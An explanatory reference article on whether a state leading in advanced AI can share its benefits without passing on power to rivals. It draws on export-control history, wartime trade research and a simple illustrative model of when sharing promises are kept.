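# Can the benefits of advanced AI be shared without sharing the power to challenge its owner?

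## What would it mean to share AI's benefits but not its power?

International AI benefit sharing is the effort to bring the gains from advanced AI to countries that do not build it. It can mean sharing what an AI system produces or sharing the system itself. Suppose an AI system designs a drug that cures a common disease. One government receives enough doses for everyone in the country who needs them, and another receives the AI system. Both can treat their sick, but the second can also design other drugs. A system good enough for that may also help its owner design a pathogen, break into computer networks or build a better AI system.

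Few people would object to sending the doses around the world, but many more would object to sending the system, and the state that owns it would object most. Can a country that dominates AI share things like the doses while keeping things like the system to itself? If it can, will it keep sharing once nobody can force it to?

The welfare of many people may depend on the answer. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and about 590 million still will in 2030 at the present rate of improvement, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Advanced AI could produce goods and revenue that bring the number down faster, but the report warns that by default the gains could go mostly to rich countries.

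### Who holds what

The *leader* is the state, or the state together with its companies, that holds the dominant AI systems and has promised to share their benefits. A *recipient* is a state the leader has promised to share them with. A *rival* is a recipient that could compete with the leader for dominance. If the United States were the leader, Kenya would be a recipient, and China would be both a recipient and a rival.

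A state needs three things to have an AI system of its own, and the government that received only doses has none of them. *Compute* is the advanced chips, and the data centres that house them, on which a developer trains and runs AI models. *Weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a finished model; anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model without asking its maker. *Know-how* is the knowledge of how to build a model, such as which data to use, how to set up the training, and what to do when it goes wrong. Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but weights are a file, and nobody can take back a file once someone has copied it. Know-how spreads through engineers and published papers.

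### A promise worth making and then worth breaking

A state that is ahead in AI, but not by enough to ignore everyone else, has a reason to promise to share the eventual gains. Rivals can still race it, steal from it, withhold minerals that its chip industry needs or, in the extreme, attack its data centres, and the promise can persuade them not to. Suppose, with invented figures, that their restraint is worth 10 to the leader and that keeping the promise later means giving up 3. The promise then leaves the leader better off by 7.

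Once the leader's systems are so far ahead that no rival can hurt it, the leader has already received the 10 or no longer needs it, and keeping its promise would only mean giving up 3. Even a government that made the promise in good faith now does better by breaking it. The plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call *time inconsistency*.

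Rivals can make the same calculation in advance. If they expect the leader to drop them, they have no reason to hold back now, and the leader never gets the 10 either. States normally deter breaches through treaties, inspectors, assets in escrow or the value of a good reputation. These methods depend on the other side still being able to punish a breach. A state whose AI had given it new weapons, enormous wealth and protection against nuclear attack might be able to break any agreement without consequence.

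Fear is a greater obstacle to sharing AI's benefits than greed. A state that AI had made very rich could supply medicines to the whole world for a tiny share of its income, and might well do so out of decency, habit, or a wish for admiration. But if what it ships helps a rival catch up, every shipment endangers its own position, and growing richer does not reduce that danger. Even a generous leader would then have a reason to stop.

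This is why benefits that carry no power are appealing. If the doses cannot help anyone threaten the leader, the leader has no reason to withhold them out of fear. But a recipient that gains no power from what it receives also gains no way to make the leader keep its promises.

### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

People who work on international AI agreements separate *benefit-sharing* from *power-sharing*. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver. Power-sharing strengthens the receiver enough to shift that balance. Medicines, disaster insurance and cleaner power stations usually count as benefit-sharing. Unmonitored use of the leader's best models, offensive weapons and a binding vote on how the leader may deploy its systems count as power-sharing, even though the vote transfers no chips or files.

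The definition depends on a transfer's effects, so the same kind of transfer can count as sharing benefits or sharing power, depending on its size and who receives it. Investing in another country's schools or power grid is clearly benefit-sharing. But a very large sum of money that the leader can never take back begins to look like power-sharing, since the recipient can spend it on anything, including data centres. It is therefore better to measure a gift's *convertibility*, the fraction of its value that the recipient can turn into the means of challenging the leader, than to draw a yes-or-no line.

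A leader that shares money through annual payments can stop paying if the recipient starts an arms programme, but it can also stop for any other reason, or for none. A recipient will therefore trust money more when nobody can take it back. That money is also the riskiest for the leader to give, because the recipient would keep it even if it started an arms programme.

Benefits alone may also fail to persuade a rival to hold back its own AI development, which is what the leader most wants. Suppose Washington asked Beijing to give up its advanced AI programme in return for medical cures and money. China would lose the one thing that could protect it if the Americans later changed their minds. It might reasonably refuse, and if tension were high enough, it might even prefer to strike American data centres before the gap became permanent. To win such a large concession, the leader might have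 to offer some real power, such as a share in control over its models or strong defensive technology. Sharing benefits while keeping power therefore suits small recipients far better than it suits the rival whose restraint matters most.

### Three routes

The GovAI report gives the most orderly account of what a leader could hand over. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and sort the options into three approaches.

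The leader could share *development resources*: computing power, data, technical talent, and information about training methods. Governments might pool computing power as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. The leader could also share *access to AI systems*, through applications, through programming interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model, or through openly released models. Companies could charge less in poorer regions, and governments could offer export finance. Finally, the leader could share *financial proceeds*, meaning some of the companies' profits or of the tax on them, through cash transfers, a global development fund, or equity in the companies. The equity option is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that investors around the world own shares in the firms that build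 the most capable AI.

Clare, Manning and Dennis compare sharing resources, access and proceeds in a summary of the report under the same title. Sharing resources does most for countries that want their own AI, but it also spreads technology with military uses and could slow work at the frontier. Sharing access is perhaps easier to arrange, but someone has to guard against misuse. Sharing proceeds leaves recipients the most freedom, but it faces large practical hurdles and may do little for countries that want to help build AI.

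Sharing development resources is the worst route for a leader worried about challengers, because those resources are compute and know-how. The other two routes are less clear-cut. "Access" covers both hosted access, where the model stays on its owner's computers and the owner can cut the user off, and open release, where anyone can download the weights and keep them. For such a leader, these are close to opposites. The report's overview even lists compute under both resources and access. The scheme sorts routes by stage of AI production, from inputs to systems to profits, so the route alone doesn't show how much power is shared.

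Dennis and colleagues find three motives for benefit sharing in the public debate: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of leading states. These motives conflict over whether sharing AI's products is enough. Someone who cares about growth can be content with the products. Someone who cares about self-determination wants the system itself, or at least the means to build one, because receiving only the products leaves a country dependent on the supplier. That dependence also gives the supplier a means of coercion, which Dennis and colleagues observe that advocates of self-determination would count as a harm and a leading state might count as an advantage.

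The report's strongest objection to benefit sharing is that it may be redundant. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. If markets spread the gains anyway, nobody needs a promise to share them. This is a good argument about today's AI. It applies less to a state that has a large lead and worries about challengers, because that state could forbid its companies to release their best models or to sell to particular customers. The promise matters when the government has taken control of what the market would otherwise have spread.

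### Offers from a position of strength

In 2024, three writers based in the United States proposed bargains of this kind. In each, America or a group of democracies would make the offer while ahead in AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would wait longest to make the offer. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the United States should first make clear that it would win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and then offer China a deal. Washington would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules for its safe use. He expected Beijing to agree because it would have no better option. But time inconsistency is most severe at that point. The leader would still gain something from a deal, since it might prevent a desperate last attempt at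 sabotage. After that danger had passed, it is hard to see what would hold the Americans to their side.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. It would then use military superiority as the stick and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot, bringing in more countries until even its opponents were better off giving up the contest. In January 2025, in an essay on chip export controls and the Chinese company DeepSeek, he added that the aim was to keep authoritarian states from military dominance, not to deny them the gains in science, medicine and quality of life. His policy goal was therefore to share AI's benefits without sharing its power, but he did not show there that this is possible.

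In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed something more like a club. Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits, particularly with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. One advantage over a single grand bargain is that members keep regulating year after year, so the leader keeps getting something in return for what it shares, at least as long as their regulation matters to it.

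### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

American policy in late 2026 relies much more on pressure than on incentives. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that President Trump does not want to share the country's technological lead with China. The two governments have nevertheless begun regular talks on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI.

The US and China set up their dialogue on super intelligence (SI) in September, when Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. The White House says the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The mandate therefore includes benefits, but the concrete business has been about risk. The two sides agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though the White House did not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence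 dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the time against any drift towards global governance. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

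Six days later the US Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction on compute, with new rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the two-day Asia-Pacific summit, and the meeting produced little on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the incident channel as agreed only in principle, with its scope and operation still unclear.

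Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would be a substantial commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included it. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference, he said that he wanted only older chips to go to China and that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, a policy that would keep compute from friendly recipients as well as rivals. The one drawback he saw in refusing to sell chips was that the Chinese would make their own.

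The governments set another session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called a grand bargain on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which in his view complicates any cooperation. China's closeness also means that neither country is yet a leader in the full sense, and that China can still offer restraint in return for a share of the benefits. A promise to share would therefore gain Washington more now than after it had won, but sharing is not on the agenda.

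## How can a gift of goods or money become a rival's power?

A leader that wants to share AI's benefits but keep its power has to decide whether goods would strengthen a rival before shipping them. Artillery clearly would, but medicine is harder to judge because a government that receives it can spend the money it saves on artillery. Governments faced much the same problem in both world wars and throughout the Cold War, when they had to decide which goods an enemy could safely have.

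### Medicines and cash

Suppose a state spends 4 units of money a year on medicines, and the leader gives it medicines worth 10. The state stops buying its own, which frees 4 units. The other 6 units' worth are medicines it would not have bought, so they free no money. If the state spends a quarter of the freed money on arms, a tenth of the gift's value has become *challenge capability*, the means to threaten the leader's position, and the gift's convertibility is 0.1.

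Now suppose the leader sends 10 in cash and the state spends it in the same way. The state puts 2.5 into arms, so convertibility is 0.25.

Economists call this effect *fungibility*. Money given for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. The convertibility of a gift in kind through this channel is the share of the gift that replaces the recipient's own spending, multiplied by the share of the freed money that goes to arms. For the medicines, that is 0.4 times 0.25, or 0.1. For cash, the first share is 1, because the recipient can spend all of the money freely.

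The risk of giving medicines depends on how much the recipient was already spending on them. A poor state that bought no medicines has no money to release, so convertibility is zero. For a rich rival that was already buying 10 or more, the gift is equivalent to cash. A larger gift need not add more arms. If the leader doubles its gift to 20, the state that used to spend 4 still has only 4 to release, so convertibility falls to 0.05 and the extra arms still come to 1.

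These figures are invented, and one of them would be hard to find in practice. A leader can read a government's health budget but can't observe what that government would have done without the gift. Statistical studies of aid and military spending try to estimate this, but it is difficult.

### Other ways from gift to weapon

A recipient can spend cash directly on arms or AI. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration opposed a 3,700-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. It worried that Europe would come to depend on Soviet energy. According to *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition* (Kierzkowski, 1988), there was also concern that the gas would earn Moscow $10–12 billion a year in hard currency, which it could spend on Western technology for its armed forces. If nobody will sell chips to a state that is building AI, its cash is less useful for that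 purpose, though it can still pay for engineers, power stations and chip factories of its own.

A buyer can learn how to make some products by taking them apart. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how US specialists checked each product for this risk in the 1970s, when the government was reviewing which products to keep from communist countries. Knowledge also spreads through people. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American firms set up joint ventures in China to reach its customers and engineers, and that these ventures significantly boosted Chinese industry, particularly semiconductors. In AI, a developer can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called *distillation*.

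When a good carries knowledge, its price is a poor guide to its value. A machine that costs 1 may save its new owner 5 in research, so a leader that judges convertibility by price will underestimate it. But not all technical knowledge helps the receiver threaten the giver. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war.

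A good with both civilian and military uses may need no conversion. Chlorine bleaches cloth and paper, and Germany first used it as a weapon against British and French troops on 22 April 1915. Britain didn't ban its sale to the enemy until 28 July, according to the political scientist Mariya Grinberg in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021). Britain had banned exports of surgical bandages from the start of the war, alongside guns and gunpowder, because an army could use them at once. A vaccine plant in Iraq later raised the same problem of dual use.

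Economic growth is the slowest way for a gift to become a rival's power, and the hardest to block. When the United States introduced peacetime export controls in 1949, it gave priority to goods with clear military uses, but its officials also worried about civilian goods that could strengthen an adversary's industrial base (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). A typical complaint, recorded in a U.S. Senate hearing from the early 1960s, was that Western chemicals, plastics and machine tools had helped communist countries export their own machinery, always with political conditions attached.

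The *conversion delay* is the time between receiving a benefit and gaining challenge capability from it. Suppose the leader builds a road worth 10, which adds 1 a year to the recipient's national income, and the state spends 4 per cent of the extra income on arms. That buys 0.04 units of arms a year, so the road takes 25 years to produce the 1 unit that the medicines produced as soon as the government spent the money they saved. Convertibility therefore has to be given for a stated period. The road's is 0.004 after one year and 0.1 after 25.

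Delay alone was worthwhile during the Cold War. American export controls were meant to "prevent or delay" improvements in Soviet-bloc military power, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987).

### Is any good strategic by nature?

The Western allies tried to close these channels with lists of controlled goods. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and met in Paris. It had no treaty and no enforcement powers, so members relied on unanimous agreement. The lists for munitions and nuclear materials caused little argument. A third list covered industrial goods with both military and civilian uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members banned the export of some of these goods outright, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed the rest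 if the seller monitored how the buyer used them.

The Foreign Operations Administration (1954), the American agency that then ran foreign aid, told Congress that the theory behind the lists was that the kind of good mattered more than the amount of trade. On that theory the lists should have changed mainly when technology did, but the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell from 265 to 170 between March and August 1954. The goods had hardly become less useful to an army in those five months, but the fighting in Korea was over, relations with Moscow were easier and the European members wanted to trade.

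Some scholars thought the idea of a strategic good was confused. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed trade controls in his textbook *International Economics* (1958), and the political scientist David Baldwin took up the subject in *Economic Statecraft* (1985), which defends economic instruments of foreign policy against the charge that they don't work. On this view, no good is strategic by nature, and what matters is how much the buyer would lose by doing without it. Førland's *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991) accordingly defines a strategic good as one that a state needs for its strategy and makes inefficiently at home. A country that makes tanks efficiently gains little from importing them. If it makes buttons inefficiently and its soldiers need uniforms, importing buttons frees workers and machines to make other things, possibly tanks.

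American officials used a cruder test. According to Klitgaard's *National Security and Export Controls* (1974), they could restrict a good if it had military uses and communist countries could neither make it nor get it elsewhere. A good that the Soviet Union could make only at enormous cost would therefore have passed as harmless. Klitgaard recommended adding economic considerations to the criteria.

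Kierzkowski's analysis of embargoes supports the economists. If other countries sell the same good, or domestic firms can quickly begin making it, an embargo costs the target no more than it had gained from trade. An embargo does serious harm when a replacement industry takes time to build. But the argument also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to find safe goods. Førland observes that very few commodities are irrelevant to a country's capacity for war, and in both world wars attempts to define contraband ended in an embargo on almost everything.

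### Grain or technology?

The dispute over what to sell Moscow is a good test of the claim. Time magazine reported that after a one-off sale of American wheat in the 1960s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he wanted to buy billions of dollars' worth of chemical and fertiliser plants. Fertiliser would have helped Soviet farmers grow their own grain, so both purchases could fill the same gap in the grain supply, even though food looked more innocent.

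In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for the Siberian pipeline while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. Michel Jobert, the French trade minister, said that if the United States cared about its embargo, it could begin by holding back eight million tons of grain. He had a point, because if grain was expensive to grow in the Soviet Union, every imported ton saved land, labour and machinery. By the economists' definition, grain might have been more strategic than a compressor that Soviet engineers could have built themselves.

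Moscow paid for its grain, so it gained less from each shipment than it would have from a gift. A buyer that pays the market price gives up money it could have spent on machine tools, so it gains only the difference between that price and the cost of growing the grain at home. Gas exports, by contrast, brought money in. A rival that receives grain for free keeps the whole saving, so a leader that gives its goods away frees more of the rival's resources than one that sells them.

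The effect of the imports also depends on what the Soviet government would have done without them. If it would have protected the army's budget and let people eat less meat, the imported grain fed people and, like the 6 units of extra medicines, freed nothing for arms. If it would have moved workers and steel from arms factories into farming, the imports let it keep them in arms production. We can work out how much an import saves from the cost of doing without it, but not whether consumers or the army get the savings.

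Technology also has longer-lasting effects than grain. When a seller stops shipping wheat, the effect of past shipments can be expected to wear off. A chemical plant runs for decades, and its engineers may learn to build a second one, which the seller can't undo. An exception that matters for AI is a factory that depends on a continuous service from abroad, which provides far less independent power than its machinery suggests. In the pipeline dispute, the American government halted work at Dresser France, which had a contract to supply 21 compressors, by ordering its parent company in Texas to cut off the data that the French company received by telephone and satellite.

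So the economists were right that no list can settle the matter for good, since the same product is worth more to one buyer than to another. But how much power a product passes on also depends on whether a buyer can copy it, how long it lasts and how many steps separate it from a weapon.

### What states sell to their enemies

War is the hardest setting for this kind of sorting, because mistakes get soldiers killed. Grinberg's research shows that many governments at war still allow some trade with the other side.

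In her theory, a state at war wants to deny the enemy anything useful, but it also wants the income from trade, which pays for its long-term security. It decides product by product, and keeps selling those that the enemy would need longer to turn into military capability than the war is likely to last. She contrasts wheat, which becomes bread in less than a day, with a bolt, which takes about 22 months to become part of a finished F-35 fighter. A state will also keep up trade that its own economy can't do without, even if the enemy benefits, until the war threatens the state's survival.

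The theory explains why a state could ban trade in a good during one war and allow it during another. In *Trade in War* (2025), Grinberg notes that Britain allowed trade in wheat with its enemy during the Crimean War but banned it a month into the First World War. India kept exporting steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war. Russian oil and gas continued to flow through Ukrainian pipelines after the invasion of 2022.

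Her most detailed evidence comes from Britain in the First World War. A prewar committee sorted goods into arms, food and raw materials, and "innocent" goods that only civilian industry used. Everyone agreed to ban arms and allow innocent goods. The committee also wanted to ban raw materials, but the Cabinet refused because a ban would take time to hurt Germany and ministers expected a short war. The Cabinet even allowed machine guns at first, because military opinion held that they were useful only in wars of attrition. Britain banned them on 3 February 1915, after trench warfare had turned the conflict into a war of attrition.

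Grinberg collected all 2,714 product descriptions that Britain barred from export during the war and found 966 that it specifically kept from the enemy. On average, Britain added finished goods to that list after about nine months, intermediate goods after a year, raw materials after a year and a half, and substitutes, the inferior materials that manufacturers use when the proper ones run out, after about two years. The dates for two kinds of army equipment follow the same order.

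| Distance from the battlefield | Riding equipment | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for use | Military saddles and harnesses: start of the war | Uniforms: start of the war |
| Main material | Leather: 6 October 1914 | Cloth for uniforms: 19 October 1914 |
| Other materials | Metal fittings: 28 July 1915 | Leather for military clothing: 3 February 1915 |
| Furthest away | Harness-making machines: 18 December 1917 | Second-hand uniforms, for reuse: 10 May 1916 |

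Britain also banned products faster when its government expected a long war. Apart from the opening months, which include the initial list, it added 6 to 12 products a month while its leaders expected victory soon, and 17 to 30 a month while they didn't.

This is good evidence that governments think about delay, though it is less precise than it looks. Nobody could measure how long Germany needed to convert each product, so Grinberg inferred it from the product's place in the manufacturing process. Officials who started with the most obviously military goods and worked outwards would have banned products in a similar order. Her data also leave out any product that Britain never banned, and the product-level test covers only exports, so we can't tell from it how much revenue mattered. But she did find that business lobbying made little difference, and that only the confectioners clearly succeeded.

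The British case should worry a leader that plans to share only harmless benefits. At the start of the war, Britain restricted only a fifth of the goods it would eventually keep from the enemy. By early 1915 it had begun to ban goods it had called innocent, and by October 1918 it had cut off all trade with the enemy. The same goods had become a threat because the war outlasted the government's forecast, which gave more and more of them time to reach the battlefield.

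Grinberg's theory needs adjusting before it can apply to gifts. A state that sells to its enemy earns revenue, which gives it a reason to accept some risk. A leader that gives benefits away earns no revenue and gets only whatever restraint its promise secures. The time horizon also differs. Grinberg expects a war between the United States and China to be short, because both have nuclear weapons, and concludes that trade in raw materials would probably continue. That is partly why she argues in *The paradox of wartime commerce* (2026) against calls for the two economies to decouple. But a contest for dominance in AI may go on in peacetime for decades, long enough for a road or a fertiliser plant to add to a rival's power.

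### If AI speeds up industry

Conversion delay is mostly the time it takes to design a weapon, build a factory and produce enough weapons to make a difference. Advanced AI could shorten each stage, though by different amounts. Suppose design takes two years, construction two and production one. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total delay falls from five years to 3.2. Robots that halved the time for construction and production would bring it down to 1.7. After that, the delay depends on steps that are hard to speed up, such as mining ore, testing weapons and training the people who will use them.

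If only the leader has this industry, the recipient converts gifts into power as slowly as before. But if the leader also shares AI services that help the recipient's engineers and factories, every other gift becomes more dangerous. Steel that would have taken five years to become weapons might take two, and a new road would lead to growth sooner. A leader that assessed its medicines, money and AI services separately would miss how the services speed up the conversion of everything else.

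The leader would be advancing too, so a weapon that takes two years to build may be useless by the time it is finished if the leader's defences have improved enough. Rapid progress would shorten the time a recipient needs to turn a gift into a weapon, but it could still make slow gifts safer, provided the leader advances faster than the recipient. Some weapons, however, don't have to be up to date. A rival with a nuclear warhead that gets through, or with a dangerous pathogen, can do terrible harm even if it lags behind in everything else.

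## Why does convertibility affect whether the leader keeps its promise?

A leader keeps a promise to share as long as it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Keeping it means giving up goods or money the leader could have used at home, and it may strengthen a state that could one day displace the leader. Convertibility affects only the harm from strengthening a rival, but that harm can be many times larger than the loss of the goods or money.

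A small model can illustrate how the two compare. It was made for this reference with invented figures, but it combines ideas that political scientists and economists have worked out in detail.

### When another state's gain becomes a threat

Suppose a deal would bring the United States 10 and China 15. Whether the United States should sign depends on whether it cares about *absolute gains*, meaning how much better off the deal leaves it, or *relative gains*, meaning how much it gains compared with China. In a long debate among scholars of international relations, liberals held that states pursue absolute gains and can therefore cooperate widely. Realists replied that states pursue relative gains, which makes cooperation much harder.

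Most earlier work explained the disagreement by different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to link the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. The same government, with the same goals, can worry about a neighbour's gains in one setting and ignore them in another. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), recounts how Powell went further in 1994, arguing that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence.

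On this view, a leader in AI has a reason to mind China getting richer or healthier only if China can use those gains against it.

The post also points to a weakness in the usual argument for keeping promises, which relies on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat loses nothing and the other player loses 10, so each is tempted to cheat. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, which gives players who expect to meet again a reason to cooperate. But this argument assumes that both players will be there for the next round, so it doesn't apply when one side can eliminate the other.

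Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, applied similar reasoning to trade. Trade makes both partners richer, and either can spend some of the gain on its armed forces. They call this effect a security externality. An importer looking for cheap steel has no reason to consider it, but a government does. They therefore expected trade to be freer among allies, who welcome each other's extra strength, than between members of opposing alliances. They tested this on eighty years of trade data beginning in 1905 and found that allies did trade considerably more with each other. However, Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, describes earlier findings on alliances and trade as inconsistent, so this literature is more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

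### The leader's choice in numbers

Suppose the leader's yearly output, Y, is 100, and its government has promised a gift, S, worth 5. The government values output logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to it. Giving the gift lowers the value of its output from ln 100 to ln 95, a loss of 0.051. We can call this loss the *consumption cost*. For small gifts, it is roughly the gift's share of output.

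The leader's power, M, is 20, and the rival's, m, is 2. Power is in the same units as output, so a state that puts one unit of output into weapons or data centres gains one unit of power. If the rival has power x, its chance of a successful challenge is

p(x) = x / (M + x)

The rival starts with a chance of 2/22, or 9 per cent. The gift raises the rival's power to m + cS, where c is the gift's convertibility. If the rival can convert the whole gift, its power rises to 7 and its chance to 7/27, or 26 per cent.

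V is the leader's loss if it is displaced. Here it is 3, about the loss on the logarithmic scale when output falls from 100 to 5. The *security cost* is V times the rise in the rival's chance. This is the leader's expected loss from the challenge capability that its sharing creates. For the fully convertible gift, it is 3 times 0.168, or 0.505.

The last term, R, is the leader's loss from reneging. It could include a damaged reputation, anger among allies, or an end to recipients' cooperation. The model takes R as given and does not specify how recipients could impose it.

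If the leader keeps its promise, it ends up with ln(Y − S) − V·p(m + cS). If it breaks the promise, it has ln Y − V·p(m) − R. Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

R ≥ −ln(1 − S/Y) + V[p(m + cS) − p(m)]

The first term on the right is the consumption cost and the second is the security cost. The table gives both for the same gift at different levels of convertibility. The last column gives the share of a year's output whose loss would hurt the leader as much as the two costs combined.

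| Convertibility | Consumption cost | Security cost | R needed to keep the promise | Equivalent loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.112 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.198 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.278 | 0.330 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.505 | 0.556 | 43% |

All five gifts cost the leader the same 5 units. It will send the harmless one if breaking its word would hurt at least as much as losing 5 per cent of a year's output, but it will send the fully convertible one only if breaking its word would hurt at least as much as losing 43 per cent. Once the rival can turn even a small part of the gift into power, at a convertibility of about 0.08, the leader worries more about the rival than about the money.

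In the earlier example, convertibility was 0.1 for the medicines and 0.25 for the cash. If R were 0.15, a leader would keep sending the medicines but stop sending the cash, even though it had promised both and both cost it the same.

### What abundance changes

Suppose advanced AI increases the leader's output and power tenfold, to 1,000 and 200, while the rival and the gift stay the same. The table separates the effects of wealth and power for the fully convertible gift.

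| Leader's position | Consumption cost | Security cost | R needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.051 | 0.505 | 0.556 |
| Ten times the output | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Ten times the power | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.123 |
| Ten times both | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.077 |

The leader in the second row is wealthier, so the gift takes only half a per cent of its output. But wealth alone does not reduce its fear of being challenged, so it still needs nearly as strong a reason to keep its promise as before. Only the increase in power reduces the security it loses by sharing.

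When both grow, both costs shrink. Fear's share of the total rises slightly, from 91 to 93 per cent, but the total is now small. A leader with an R of 0.1 would at first have kept only promises with a convertibility below about 0.08, but after the growth it would keep all of them. This is the main reason to expect convertibility to matter less to a leader with a very wide lead.

The lead also has to last. If the rival is likely to catch up by other means, it will still have the arms it built with the gift when the two are closer in power, and a government that plans for decades will take that risk into account now. Repeated gifts also add up. Ten yearly gifts with a convertibility of 0.1 give the rival the same 5 units of power as one gift with a convertibility of 1.

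Abundance does solve part of the problem. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call some values resource-satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources is enough to satisfy them. Ending hunger is one example. They argue that a wide range of such values should be realised once doing so takes only a minute fraction of the world's resources. The model's logarithmic scale captures some of this, because each extra unit matters less to a rich government than to a poor one. A government that valued its thousandth unit as much as its first would lose as much by giving the same gift after the growth as before.

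Security is different because it depends on what other states have. If the leader's output and power, the rival's power and the gift all grew tenfold, the ratios in the formula would stay the same, and so would the costs. At full convertibility, the leader would still need an R of 0.556.

A promise of a fixed amount becomes easier for the leader to keep as it grows, but many proposals would share a percentage of AI profits or national income. Under a percentage promise, convertibility matters just as much after the leader has pulled ahead. Suppose the leader promises 5 per cent of its output, and its output and power grow tenfold while the rival's power stays at 2. The gift is now worth 50. If the rival could convert all of it, its power would rise from 2 to 52 against the leader's 200, and the R needed would be 0.641, more than before the growth. At a convertibility of 0.1, the R needed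 would be only 0.123.

R may shrink too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival if it gained overwhelming power through AI. They expect that it would lose little, perhaps almost nothing, from the damage to its international reputation if it broke such a promise, because a state that no longer needs others has less to fear from their disapproval. A government might also forfeit money if it broke its word, but sums that are large today could look trivial after rapid growth. In the model, the R needed for the fully convertible gift falls about sevenfold when output and power grow tenfold. If the actual R started at just the level required and fell by more than that, the leader would break its promise, even though a much smaller R would now be enough to make it keep its word.

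Patell and Guest don't think R would vanish. A dominant America might still prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant. They also doubt that overwhelming power is certain, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from an adversary's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. If it can't, it could end up in the second row of the table, very rich but still afraid.

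### How much there is to lose

V has a large effect on the result because it multiplies everything the rival gains. If V were 1, the security cost of the fully convertible gift at the start would be 0.168. A government that expected displacement to mean the destruction of its country might set V at 10, which would raise the security cost to 1.68. Even after the tenfold growth, that government's security cost would be 0.24, nearly fifty times the cost of the goods.

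V also depends on who the rival is. Washington would presumably mind being overtaken by Canada much less than by China, as Gowa and Mansfield argue about allies. A leader could therefore share quite convertible benefits with friends while refusing them to an adversary. If V is zero, sharing has no security cost, however convertible the benefits are.

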